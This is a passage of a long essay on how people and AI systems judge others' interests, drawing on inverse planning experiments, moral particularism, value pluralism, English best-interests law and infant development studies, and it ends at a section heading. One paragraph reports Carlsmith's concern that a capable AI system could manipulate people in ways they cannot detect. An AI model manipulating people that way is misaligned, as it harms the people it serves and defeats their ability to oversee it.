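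Language models have one advantage over people as subjects because researchers can tell them what to care about and then check the estimates against the instructions. Across 23 sets of instructed priorities, the estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Estimating wants and errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming almost no errors. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Abels and colleagues can't tell whether the models followed the instruction less in the second game or whether that game revealed their priorities less clearly.

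They also note that estimating both parts together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. Their method allows only non-negative values of *β*, and it starts by favouring explanations in which the player chooses nearly perfectly. They chose the possible kinds of error themselves and estimated only the sizes from the data. A learner could try to discover the kinds of error as well, by fitting the whole planner from scratch, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would then apply in full. The learner would need to know already what people want in some situations, or to assume that people are usually close to rational.

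### Inferring one value from another

We know that most people would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, even though we have never seen them react to one. A machine that learns only from people's choices would have no evidence about this preference, or about how people value new technologies and unprecedented disasters. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes that the machine could infer such values from values it already knows. People value many things because of what they lead to, so anyone who knows that a man values his health, and that he knows scorpions sting, can infer that he would not want one in his bedroom.

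In the proposed formula, the value of an outcome *o* is its value in itself, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + Impact(*o*, *x*₂) + …

For an outcome *x* that either happens or doesn't, the impact works out as

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* | *o*) − *P*(*x* | not *o*)]

The first bracket is how much the person cares about *x*, and the second is how much they think *o* changes the chance of *x*. Suppose someone values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact is −100 × −0.06, or 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 5. Someone who dislikes flu just as much but believes the vaccine raises the risk will give vaccination a negative value.

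The scorpion is an easy test, because a survey would give the same answer for almost anybody. A zoologist who has waited months for a live specimen is a better test. A machine that relied on averages would predict that she doesn't want the scorpion in her house, but one given information about her work and her locked glass tank could infer that she does.

The formula does surprisingly well on the harder case of the drunk guest. Suppose that sleeping in his own bed is worth 10 to him, a crash is worth −1,000, and staying at his friend's house is worth 0. If he thinks driving adds a 0.1 percent chance of a crash, driving is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to him, which explains why he is shouting for his keys. If the real figure is 2 percent, driving is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Only the beliefs differ between the two calculations. Replacing his beliefs with true ones turns a prediction of what he will demand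 into an estimate of what he would want if informed, which is much closer to his interest.

de Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two a machine should act on, giving the example of a person who smokes because he wrongly thinks it is nearly harmless. The proposal also comes with no experiment. It claims that human values are less complicated than they look, but much of the complexity may simply move into the person's beliefs and the things they value for their own sake. Nothing in the formula supplies those basic values. The widow deciding whether to take the grief pill may regard grief as pure suffering or as part of loving her husband, and knowing her other values may not reveal which. The formula also works just as well with the sign of every value reversed.

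### Where the formulas stop

In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied the possible answers or decided in advance which wants and errors their model could consider. The onlooker at the party thinks of embarrassment in front of the other guests without being given a list, but a model that has no term for embarrassment can't infer it from any amount of shouting. Long lists are also a problem, because even 20 wants that a person may or may not have produce more than a million combinations, not counting beliefs. Some researchers now combine inverse planning with language models, as Cuzzolin reports, and a language model could plausibly suggest the few explanations worth checking.

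The mazes also leave out most of what people use to understand one another, including faces, tone of voice and what someone says about himself. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues exclude situations where cultural norms affect a choice. A guest who refuses a second helping may be full or may be waiting for his host to insist, and how awkward he would find it to accept too soon depends on where he grew up.

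The formulas are consistent with both Armstrong's view and Byrnes's, because the correlations would be the same whether the brain did inverse planning with inborn machinery or learned to do it from examples. The experiments do make it harder to argue that people's judgements are too vague to model mathematically, at least for judgements about where a dot is going.

Most of these models treat a person's basic wants as numbers that exist before anyone looks for them. In the café example, the woman either likes the far café 2 units more or likes both the same, and the observer only has to find out which. If she has never compared the cafés and her answer would depend on how he asked, neither hypothesis is true, but Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between the two.

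## The view that there is no fixed function to write down

A woman who has never compared two cafés may have no preference between them. Some philosophers make the much broader claim that there is no formula behind people's judgements, even where people judge confidently and agree, as they do about the drunk guest's keys.

### Why kindness might have no rulebook

The best-known argument for this view comes from McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. He is writing about how a good person acts, but his main example is kindness, which involves judging what is good for others. A kind person can't simply be gentle with people's feelings, because although sometimes it matters most that someone will be upset, at other times someone else's right to something matters more. The host upsets her guest by keeping his keys, but she is kinder than a friend who calms him by handing them over.

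McDowell's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably sees what a situation calls for. She does this neither by luck nor by blind habit, so it is a form of knowledge.
2. Philosophers tend to assume that she must be applying a general principle, even if she can't put it into words. Her judgement would follow from the principle and the facts, as the conclusion of a proof follows from its premises.
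3. But an adult's moral outlook doesn't fit into principles. However carefully she wrote hers down, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind.
4. People insist on a hidden principle because they think she couldn't judge consistently without one.
5. Rules don't guarantee consistency even in arithmetic, so this is a bad reason.
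6. Her judgements can therefore be consistent and correct with no principle behind them.

The fifth step relies on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and ours, and so does his remark that he was adding 2 each time. We confidently expect other people to write 1002. McDowell thinks we are right to, but that our confidence rests on a shared sense of which things are similar, which people have because of their common nature and way of life. The same sense lets a child who has seen a few examples of kindness recognise new ones.

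The argument depends mainly on the third step, and McDowell says little to support it beyond citing Aristotle and saying that codification should seem implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. The fifth step can't make up for this, because anyone can write down the rule "add 2" and any pocket calculator can follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that if considerations about rule-following show that principles can't fully capture moral judgement, they seem to show the same for every other concept. It also notes that people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar, so the feeling of seeing an answer directly isn't evidence against rules.

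### Reasons that change sides

Further support for the third step comes from Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. His main argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and against it in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. The object's appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, rather than supporting the original one and being outweighed by other evidence.

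Evidence about people's interests works the same way. If a man asks a friend for a loan four times in one evening, this usually suggests that the money would do him good, but if he is a gambler standing outside a casino, each further request suggests that it would harm him.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, reply that the changes may themselves follow a rule. "Pleasure is good unless it is malicious" is a principle, even though it allows pleasure to count differently in different cases. Dancy answers that if such principles happened to fit all the cases, it would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness is, because if being good simply is being a non-malicious pleasure, the fit is no accident. So Dancy's argument doesn't prove that codification is impossible, but it does count against a common kind of objective, which gives each good thing a fixed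 number of points and adds them up.

If an experienced judge of people doesn't know principles, she must know something else, which Dancy compares to knowing the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although no single core meaning covers both. They know a range of things the word can do and can recognise new ones. The comparison suggests that nobody could program the ability to judge interests by hand. It gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't learn it, since language models have learned to use "and" competently from examples.

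### The rule inside a finite brain

An obvious reply is that a brain has a finite number of cells and obeys physical laws, so some finite procedure must lead from the situations a person meets to her judgements about them. Writing that procedure down would codify her outlook. A related argument starts from a claim most philosophers accept, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that a mathematical function pairs every complete description of a situation with the right verdict.

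According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that a pairing like this isn't a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A brain's procedure has similar defects. Churchland's *Rules* describes a toy neural network that sorts pictures of faces into five emotions. It has 4,096 input cells with 80 connections each, so its skill lies in the strengths of 327,680 connections, none of which is a statement about smiles. A human brain has vastly more connections than this network.

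Churchland also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all her language to a stroke. She could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. This is only a family recollection, and rules may have helped her learn fairness, but it suggests that she didn't need to consult any by then. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. McDowell's claim is most plausible if it means that no surveyable rule captures good judgement. The procedure in a brain is finite, but it is too long and complex for anyone to state or use.

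Even if somebody could write out the function, it would only be what Armstrong and Mindermann call a policy. It would reproduce all of a person's judgements, including those she makes when tired, prejudiced or drunk, without marking which are mistakes.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reach related conclusions from within AI research. They criticise four assumptions they think dominate the field. One assumption concerns expected utility, the average of the scores an action could lead to, weighted by their likelihood.

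| Assumption | Their objection | Their alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a score that represents their preferences | People err systematically, and they construct preferences from reasons and values | Model the reasons, and the limits on people's time and thought |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so AI systems should too | An agent can be rational without ranking everything, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Build systems with preferences that are coherent only locally, or that reason about preferences |
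| A system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, and they conflict across situations | Hold the system to the standard of a good assistant |
| A system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | The total may not match people's welfare or what they find acceptable | Use norms that the people affected can agree on |

A woman choosing between a democracy where she would be at serious risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither and still not think them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and object that a single score can't represent it. They cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

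The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses a test that distinguishes a gap from a tie in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). If two options are tied, a small improvement to either one should settle the choice. So if the secure country adds slightly to its pensions and the woman is still undecided, the countries weren't tied.

No utility function *U* can represent her attitude. If she prefers neither country, *U*(stay) must equal *U*(move). Better pensions make moving more attractive, so *U*(move with pension) is greater than *U*(move) and therefore greater than *U*(stay). The function implies that she now prefers to move, but she doesn't.

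Giving each option two scores, one for freedom and one for security, removes the contradiction. Suppose staying scores (9, 3), moving scores (2, 8), and moving with the better pension scores (2, 9). One option beats another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Moving with the better pension then beats moving without it, but neither beats staying.

Chang says options like these are "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A sceptic could say that one country is better for the woman and she doesn't know which. Chang replies that people can be undecided in the same way when they have nothing left to find out, such as when they compare the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Other philosophers think that "better" is merely vague in such cases, which is harder to rule out. Whether the countries are on a par or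 "better" is vague, a machine trying to predict which is better for her has no single right answer to find.

Chang also thinks that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them reasons they didn't have before. She therefore argues in *Human in the Loop!* (2024) that AI systems should leave hard choices to people. To do that, a system would first have to recognise hard choices, and success on easy cases is poor evidence that it can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on problems such as who should receive a scarce organ. It found that models can seem to match people in clear cases and diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

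Pairs of scores are still mathematics, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject formal models altogether. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for concepts such as health and honesty, which both describe and evaluate. McDowell would probably accept the stages but deny that any rule governs the weighing.

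In response to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they also propose that a learner assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. The learner can then explain many mistakes as shortcuts, and may avoid concluding that people pursue the opposite of what they want. Like the formulas for inverse planning, this proposal depends on the normative assumption that people are trying to get what they want.

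*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), a review on Google Research's site of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, reports that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. If McDowell is right that no definition would be complete, the lack of one is excusable. Relying on preferences is a more serious problem, because a record of which of two answers a person picked doesn't show why she picked it or whether she thought the two were comparable. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest the values built into AI systems as developers replace human raters with other models.

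### Managing without a definition

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles instead of satisfying preferences. The people affected would negotiate those norms. Systems with narrow jobs would then need to understand less about people's interests. A pharmacy's system should catch a dangerous combination of drugs, but it doesn't have to know whether a customer's marriage is good for her. A good general-purpose assistant, however, presumably looks after its user's interests, and knowing its role isn't enough to determine what those are.

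In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. No contract covers everything, because the parties can't foresee every event, describe it precisely or prove in court that it happened. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path if nobody thought to mention the vase. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because shared norms supply terms that nobody wrote down, and courts can enforce some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to learn to fill gaps in this way. Contracts are good evidence that people can cooperate without a complete specification, but they work because workers and judges already have a sense of what is reasonable, which a machine would have to acquire.

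English law takes a similar approach to interests themselves. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who decides on behalf of an adult who can't make a particular decision must act in that person's "best interests". The Act gives a checklist instead of a definition. The decision-maker must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain the ability to decide, involve the person as far as possible, and take into account their past and present wishes, beliefs and values. The decision-maker must also consult carers and others close to the person where practicable. The Act warns against assumptions based merely on age, appearance or behaviour, and under it an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone is unable to decide.

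The list works well for the drunk guest. He will be able to decide for himself by morning, his sober wishes are easy to guess, and his wife can be consulted by phone. But the Act gives the items no weights, and in harder cases the result depends on how they are weighed. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a hospital asked for permission to amputate the infected leg of a 73-year-old man who had a long-standing mental illness and refused the operation. Without it, he would soon die. The judge visited him in hospital and decided that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. He gave weight to the man's religious beliefs even though they were connected to his illness. Another judge could have gone through the same checklist, treated those beliefs as symptoms, and allowed the amputation, because the Act leaves judges to decide which of a person's wishes are really his.

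### Going on in the human way

Judges and philosophers must extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. In an essay on AI systems that do "human-like philosophy", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, compares this to a central problem in machine learning, how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. People start with intuitions about ordinary cases, look for principles that fit them, and test those principles on strange cases. When a principle and an intuition conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. Through this process, someone who has always thought that eating meat is fine may decide that it is wrong.

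Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept, especially in ethics. People may still want an AI system to extend their concepts as they would, simply because that way is theirs. Teaching it to do so might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics. This is close to McDowell's view that people extend concepts in the same way because they share a form of life, but a machine doesn't share human nature, a difficulty McDowell didn't have to consider. People also differ in how they would extend a concept, and Carlsmith leaves open whose way the machine should follow.

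He doesn't think the match has to be exact. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and so could a machine with a slightly inhuman idea of it. Odd cases also often matter less. For instance, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive. When a machine is unsure, it can often ask.

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. A very capable system might influence people in ways they can't understand, so they couldn't check whether they would call it manipulation. Asking them wouldn't help if the way the system asked affected their answer. Some questions about interests may have the same problem. The widow deciding whether to take the pill that ends grief can't rely on how she would feel afterwards, because the pill would change that.

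### A machine still has to do something

All these views face the objection that a robot holding a drunk man's keys has to either hand them over or not, whatever its designers think about formulas. Once training has fixed the numbers inside the robot, each input leads to a given output, or to fixed odds of each output, so its behavior is a function. Designers who refuse to write a function down still end up with one, and they may understand it less well than if they had tried to write it.

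McDowell could accept this. The machine's function is a policy, which determines what the machine does without defining what is good for the man, just as a judge can rule on every case without having a formula. The machine can also ask for help, but asking is one of its outputs, so the function also has to determine when to ask. A robot also gains little by asking a drunk man whether he is drunk, because his answer may be unreliable.

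Training is harder to reconcile with these views because it usually works by increasing or reducing a number. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, points out that some aims may be impossible to express in a programming language. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the woman choosing between countries and thinks neither is better, but doesn't think they are equal either. If the form has only two buttons, the rater has to press one, and the training data will contain a ranking the rater never made. A third button for "can't compare" would record the rater's view accurately, but designers would still have to decide what the model should learn from it.

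They would also have to check the result. If no usable rule captures good judgement about interests, they can't compare the machine's function with a written standard, so they can only ask people, case by case, whether its verdicts are right. That works for the car keys, where almost everyone agrees, but for the man with the infected leg the answer may depend on whom they ask.

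## Whether the human sense of others' interests is inborn or learned

Armstrong thinks that evolution gave people shared mechanisms for understanding one another, whereas Byrnes and Turner think that people learn most of this ability, starting from simple inborn drives. Babies and toddlers are a good source of evidence because they have had little time to learn. Psychologists can't question babies about other people's interests, so they test simpler abilities, which appear at different ages. For example, a child may recognize what someone is reaching for before she understands that other people like things she doesn't, and she may want to help before she can tell what would help.

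The age at which a child first shows an ability is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the ability is inborn. A six-month-old who has been awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,800 hours to watch people pick things up, so she could have learned an ability that appears at that age. An ability that appears late could still be inborn, just as adult teeth come in years after birth without being learned.

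### Seeing what someone is after

In 1998, Amanda Woodward published the standard test of whether babies see goals. A baby watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right. Then the toys swap places. If the baby saw the earlier reaches as attempts to get the bear, she should be more surprised when the hand goes left again and takes the ball than when it goes right for the bear. If she saw them only as movements to the left, the reach to the right should surprise her. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the same place for a different toy. Babies who saw an inanimate object touch the toy didn't show this pattern.

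Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, usually fail this test. But Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, cite an experiment in which babies of that age passed after practicing reaching with sticky mittens that picked up toys on contact. This suggests that babies learn what a reach is for by making one, but Woo argues that they can infer the goal of a reach without ever having made one. Even if Woo is right, babies may still need to have watched other people.

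In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether babies can tell how much someone wants something. In their first experiment, 24 ten-month-olds watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one companion but turn back from a medium barrier. For a second companion, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. The character therefore reached both companions equally often, and only the effort it would make for each differed. When it could reach both equally easily, the babies looked longer if it chose the companion for whom it had made less effort.

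Another 24 babies saw ramps of different steepness instead of barriers, and 32 saw gaps of different widths. On average, the 80 babies looked at the unexpected choice for 27 seconds and the expected one for 21.6 seconds. Height, distance or speed alone can't explain all three results, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the babies were weighing effort against reward, much as the five-year-olds did with the puppets and the crackers. Liu and colleagues say their experiments don't show where the ability comes from. Ten-month-olds can't jump gaps, but they have lifted their arms against gravity and watched other people exert themselves.

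Looking times are also hard to interpret. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely show which. Many researchers have used Woodward's test successfully, so its result is better supported than that of any single experiment about effort.

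### Whether babies side with helpers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) was for years the best-known evidence that some concern for others is inborn. Babies watched a character try to climb a hill and fail. A second character then pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When the experimenters offered the babies the last two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the one that had helped. HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quotes the paper's conclusion that the capacity to judge others by how they treat people is "universal and unlearned".

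A few dozen babies in Connecticut were weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since they had already spent months depending on people who helped them. Other laboratories also had trouble repeating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, using animated videos. Exactly half of the infants reached for the helper, as would be expected by chance.

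The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, which followed a plan registered in advance. The analysis covered the choices of 567 infants aged about five to ten months. Some saw a helper and a hinderer, and others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill. Among infants who saw the helper and hinderer, 49 percent chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

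The original experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that babies judge others by how they treat people, and the claim that this ability is unlearned has lost its main support. Babies may still have the ability. McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to separate the effect of the method from other influences, including the Covid-19 pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers in babies who watched a scene with a ball instead of a hill. It measured where the babies looked, and suggests that this may be more sensitive than having them reach for one character. But even a real preference for helpers would not show that babies want to help others.

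A 2013 experiment that Hobbs and Spelke describe comes closer to what the host does for her drunk guest. Ten-month-olds preferred a helper who opened the way to the object another character had chosen earlier, but only if the helper had seen that character choose it. This suggests the babies took account of what the helper knew. However, this experiment also relied on babies choosing between characters, so it needs a large replication too.

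### Willing toddlers who hand over the wrong thing

Toddlers' own behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met was having trouble. In one, he dropped a marker and tried but failed to reach it. In the matching control, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each child saw half the situations with a problem and half without one.

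In six of the ten situations, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. Twenty-two of them helped at least once without reward or praise, usually within ten seconds and before he had looked at them or spoken. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also handed over objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem, such as a closed cabinet. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that chimpanzees are willing to help but are worse than children at seeing what someone needs.

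They add that 18-month-old children are too young to have had much spoken encouragement to help. That makes deliberate teaching a less likely explanation, but by that age other people have been helping the children for a year and a half.

Hobbs and Spelke show that toddlers can be willing to help someone without understanding what she wants. In their first experiment, 14-month-olds passed a version of Woodward's test with a woman who reached for either a bear or a ball. In a later one, 18 other 14-month-olds saw her choose one of two objects several times. Both objects then moved out of her sight, and she held out her hand and asked for help. The children gave her something on 72 percent of trials. Over four trials, they gave her the object she had chosen 1.28 times on average and the other one 1.61 times, not a significant difference. Showing a new group her choice up to 12 times didn't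 reliably improve their choices. Two-year-olds did better, giving her the right object 2.78 times on average and the wrong one 1.56 times.

The younger children helped correctly only when the woman could see the object and was looking at it and reaching towards it. They may not have understood that her preference would last, or they may have wanted to see what she would do with the other toy.

### Broccoli and crackers

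Helping someone also requires knowing that she may not like what the helper likes. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested whether young children know this in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, with 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child tasted raw broccoli and fish-shaped crackers, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. She put her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Lucas and colleagues (2014) report in *The Child as Econometrician* how often the children offered her the food she had liked.

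| Age | When she liked the crackers | When she liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 76% | 69% |

The younger children gave her what they liked themselves. Most of the older ones gave her broccoli, although they would not have wanted it. Hobbs and Spelke note that in later studies even the older children's success was fragile.

Lucas and colleagues explain the change as sensible learning. A child who assumes everyone likes the same things has a simple theory that fits most of what she sees, since most people prefer crackers to raw broccoli. As she sees more people disagree, a theory that allows for different tastes starts to explain the evidence better.

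If this explanation is right, children who see more evidence should make the change earlier. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Learning to reason about desires* with 55 children aged 14 to 17 months. At first, only 15 gave the experimenter the food she liked. The other 40 were then trained. Half of them saw two adults who liked different toys, and an adult whose taste in food was the opposite of the child's. The other half saw adults who agreed with each other and with the child. Immediately after training, 7 of the 20 children in each group gave the experimenter the food she liked. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement did so, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not.

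The groups are small, and the delay is odd enough that someone should repeat the experiment. But it is better evidence for learning than any comparison of ages, because the researchers changed only what the children saw. It also shows how much the children understood before they came to the laboratory. A child who learns from a disgusted face that an adult dislikes crackers must already connect that expression with wanting or not wanting something.

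All these tests concern wants, not interests. Repacholi and Gopnik cite research in which children of around 18 months tended to comfort others with what they themselves found comforting, such as their own favourite toy. Alia Martin and Kristina Olson found in 2013 that three-year-olds could act more like the host with the keys. When an adult who wanted to pour water asked for a cup that was broken, the children tended to hand her a working one. Interests also extend over time, and *What will you want tomorrow?* found that children, unlike adults, mispredict what another person will want later. For example, a child could know that a guest wants more cake but not foresee that he will feel sick.

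### Learning to talk about minds

The host also has to recognise that her guest falsely believes he can drive. Children usually pass the Sally and Anne test of false belief at around four. A group of deaf adults in Nicaragua gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people can pass it without much language about minds.

Nicaragua had no established sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together and they began to create one. The first pupils had few signs for thinking and knowing. Children who arrived from the mid-1980s on learned a richer language and added to it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave signers from both groups false-belief tests that used pictures and needed very little language. The older signers, mostly in their twenties, did worse than the younger ones, mostly in their teens. About two years later, the older signers had learned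 more signs for mental states, and their scores had improved.

The study had fewer than twenty signers, and other things in their lives may have changed over those two years. But the older ones had watched people all their lives and still had not done well on a test that most four-year-olds pass. This would be hard to explain if the ability to understand false beliefs simply matured with age.

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith (2014) argue that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so evolution has not had time to produce inborn machinery for it. Yet a practised reader can't look at a word without reading it, and parts of the brain come to specialise in reading. Children may likewise learn to explain people's behaviour by their thoughts and feelings because they keep hearing adults do it, in remarks such as "he's crying because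 he thinks you've gone". Heyes and Frith allow that infants may have simpler abilities that develop without teaching.

Comparing mind reading to reading print doesn't prove that people learn both in the same way. The comparison may also be misleading, because children who aren't taught to read usually don't learn to, while nearly all children come to understand something about other people.

### Whether understanding takes a similar mind

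If people understand one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, they should best understand people like themselves. Psychologists long explained the social difficulties of autistic people as a weakness in their theory of mind. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed that the difficulty is mutual, and called it the "double empathy problem". He argued that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they experience the world differently, but that people notice only the minority's mistakes.

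Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2020 with a method like the children's game of telephone. One person hears a story and tells it to the next, who passes it on, and the researchers count how many details survive. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which analysed recordings from the same experiment, reports that 72 adults took part, with 24 in all-autistic chains, 24 in all-non-autistic chains and 24 in mixed chains. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) summarise the experiment in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, writing that autistic people passed on information to each other as well as non-autistic people did, but less got through when the two groups mixed.

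This fitted Milton's account well, but the 72 people formed only nine chains of eight, three of each kind. One forgetful person near the start of a chain affects everyone after them, so a few such people could change the comparison.

In 2025 a larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 adults. The researchers also varied whether the story was true or fictional, and whether they told participants who in their chain was autistic. They had predicted that mixed chains would lose more information than single-type chains, but found no difference. They suggest that a more varied group of participants or changes in method might explain why the earlier result didn't recur. People in non-autistic chains reported more rapport, meaning they felt more at ease with each other, and telling participants about the diagnoses increased rapport.

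The earlier finding that autistic people pass information to one another well still holds, and it counts against the idea that they are simply bad at communicating. But the evidence that pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person communicate worse is now weak. How well people felt they were getting on was also a poor predictor of how much information reached the other person.

Neither experiment fully tests Milton's idea, because someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing what would be good for the person who told it. Autistic and non-autistic people also share much, including hunger, pain and usually a language. A machine shares much less with either group, so even a firm result here would be only weak evidence about whether a machine's differences from people prevent it from understanding them.

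### The lawyer who went to court

People who grow up in different places learn to explain behaviour differently. Joan Miller (1984) asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, in southern India, to explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. She interviewed adults and children aged 8, 11 and 15. American adults mentioned lasting character traits about twice as often as Indian adults, who mentioned the person's circumstances about twice as often as the Americans did. The eight-year-olds in the two countries gave fairly similar explanations, and the gap widened with age.

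In one story, a lawyer's motorcycle passenger hit his head when a tyre burst. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court without asking how serious the injury was, and the passenger died. An American said the lawyer did this because he was irresponsible, while an Indian said he had a duty to be in court for his client.

Because the difference grew as the children got older, they probably learned it from the people around them. But Miller's participants were explaining behaviour, and people who disagree about why the lawyer left could still agree that the passenger needed him to stay. Disagreement about why someone acts matters more when somebody has to decide how to help. A host who thinks her guest wants his keys because he is reckless may only keep them from him. If she thinks he wants them because he has to open his shop at six, she may also offer to drive him there in the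 morning.

Most infant research can't show whether babies in different cultures start out alike. McMillan and colleagues report that in the first ManyBabies project, which covered 67 laboratories, babies generally preferred the sing-song speech that adults use with infants. But the recordings were in North American English, and babies growing up with that language had a stronger preference. Researchers at a single laboratory in Boston could easily have assumed that babies everywhere had an equally strong preference.

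### What a child's route says about a machine's

The evidence supports a mixture of Armstrong's view and Byrnes's. Babies see actions as aimed at goals so early, and with so little experience of their own, that they probably have some inborn help. The case for learning is stronger for knowing that tastes differ and for understanding false beliefs, which seems to depend partly on language. Judging the drunk guest's interests takes both, so an inborn sense of goals would not be enough. The origin of concern for others is the least certain. Toddlers' eagerness to help fits the inborn social drives that Byrnes proposes, but no experiment here rules out that they learn it from their caregivers.

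None of this settles what a language model can learn. Even if babies are born expecting people to have goals, a different kind of learner with far more examples may be able to learn the same expectation. Foals evolved to stand within a couple of hours of birth, without lessons, yet engineers have trained robots to walk by trial and error. Babies may need a head start because they have so few examples to learn from.

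Proof that children learn the whole ability would not settle whether AI systems can learn it either, because children start with different capacities and don't learn from text. The toddlers in Doan's study had just tasted the crackers when they saw an adult pull a face at one. They had felt disgust, and could compare her reaction with their own. A model trained only on text has never tasted anything, but its training data includes what enormous numbers of adults wrote about what they liked, regretted and did for each other, which no toddler has read.

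The Nicaraguan signers are perhaps the closest human case, since new words seem to have taught them something that years of watching people had not. But they had often been wrong about things themselves before they learned a sign for it, so they could connect the sign to their own experience. Only tests of the models themselves can show whether a learner without that experience can get as much from the words.

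## How well people and AI systems judge a person's interests

Researchers need to know how well people judge each other's interests before they can tell whether language models do it as well. Almost everyone agrees that taking a drunk guest's car keys is in the guest's interest, but in harder cases people are often wrong even about those closest to them.

### Relatives at the bedside

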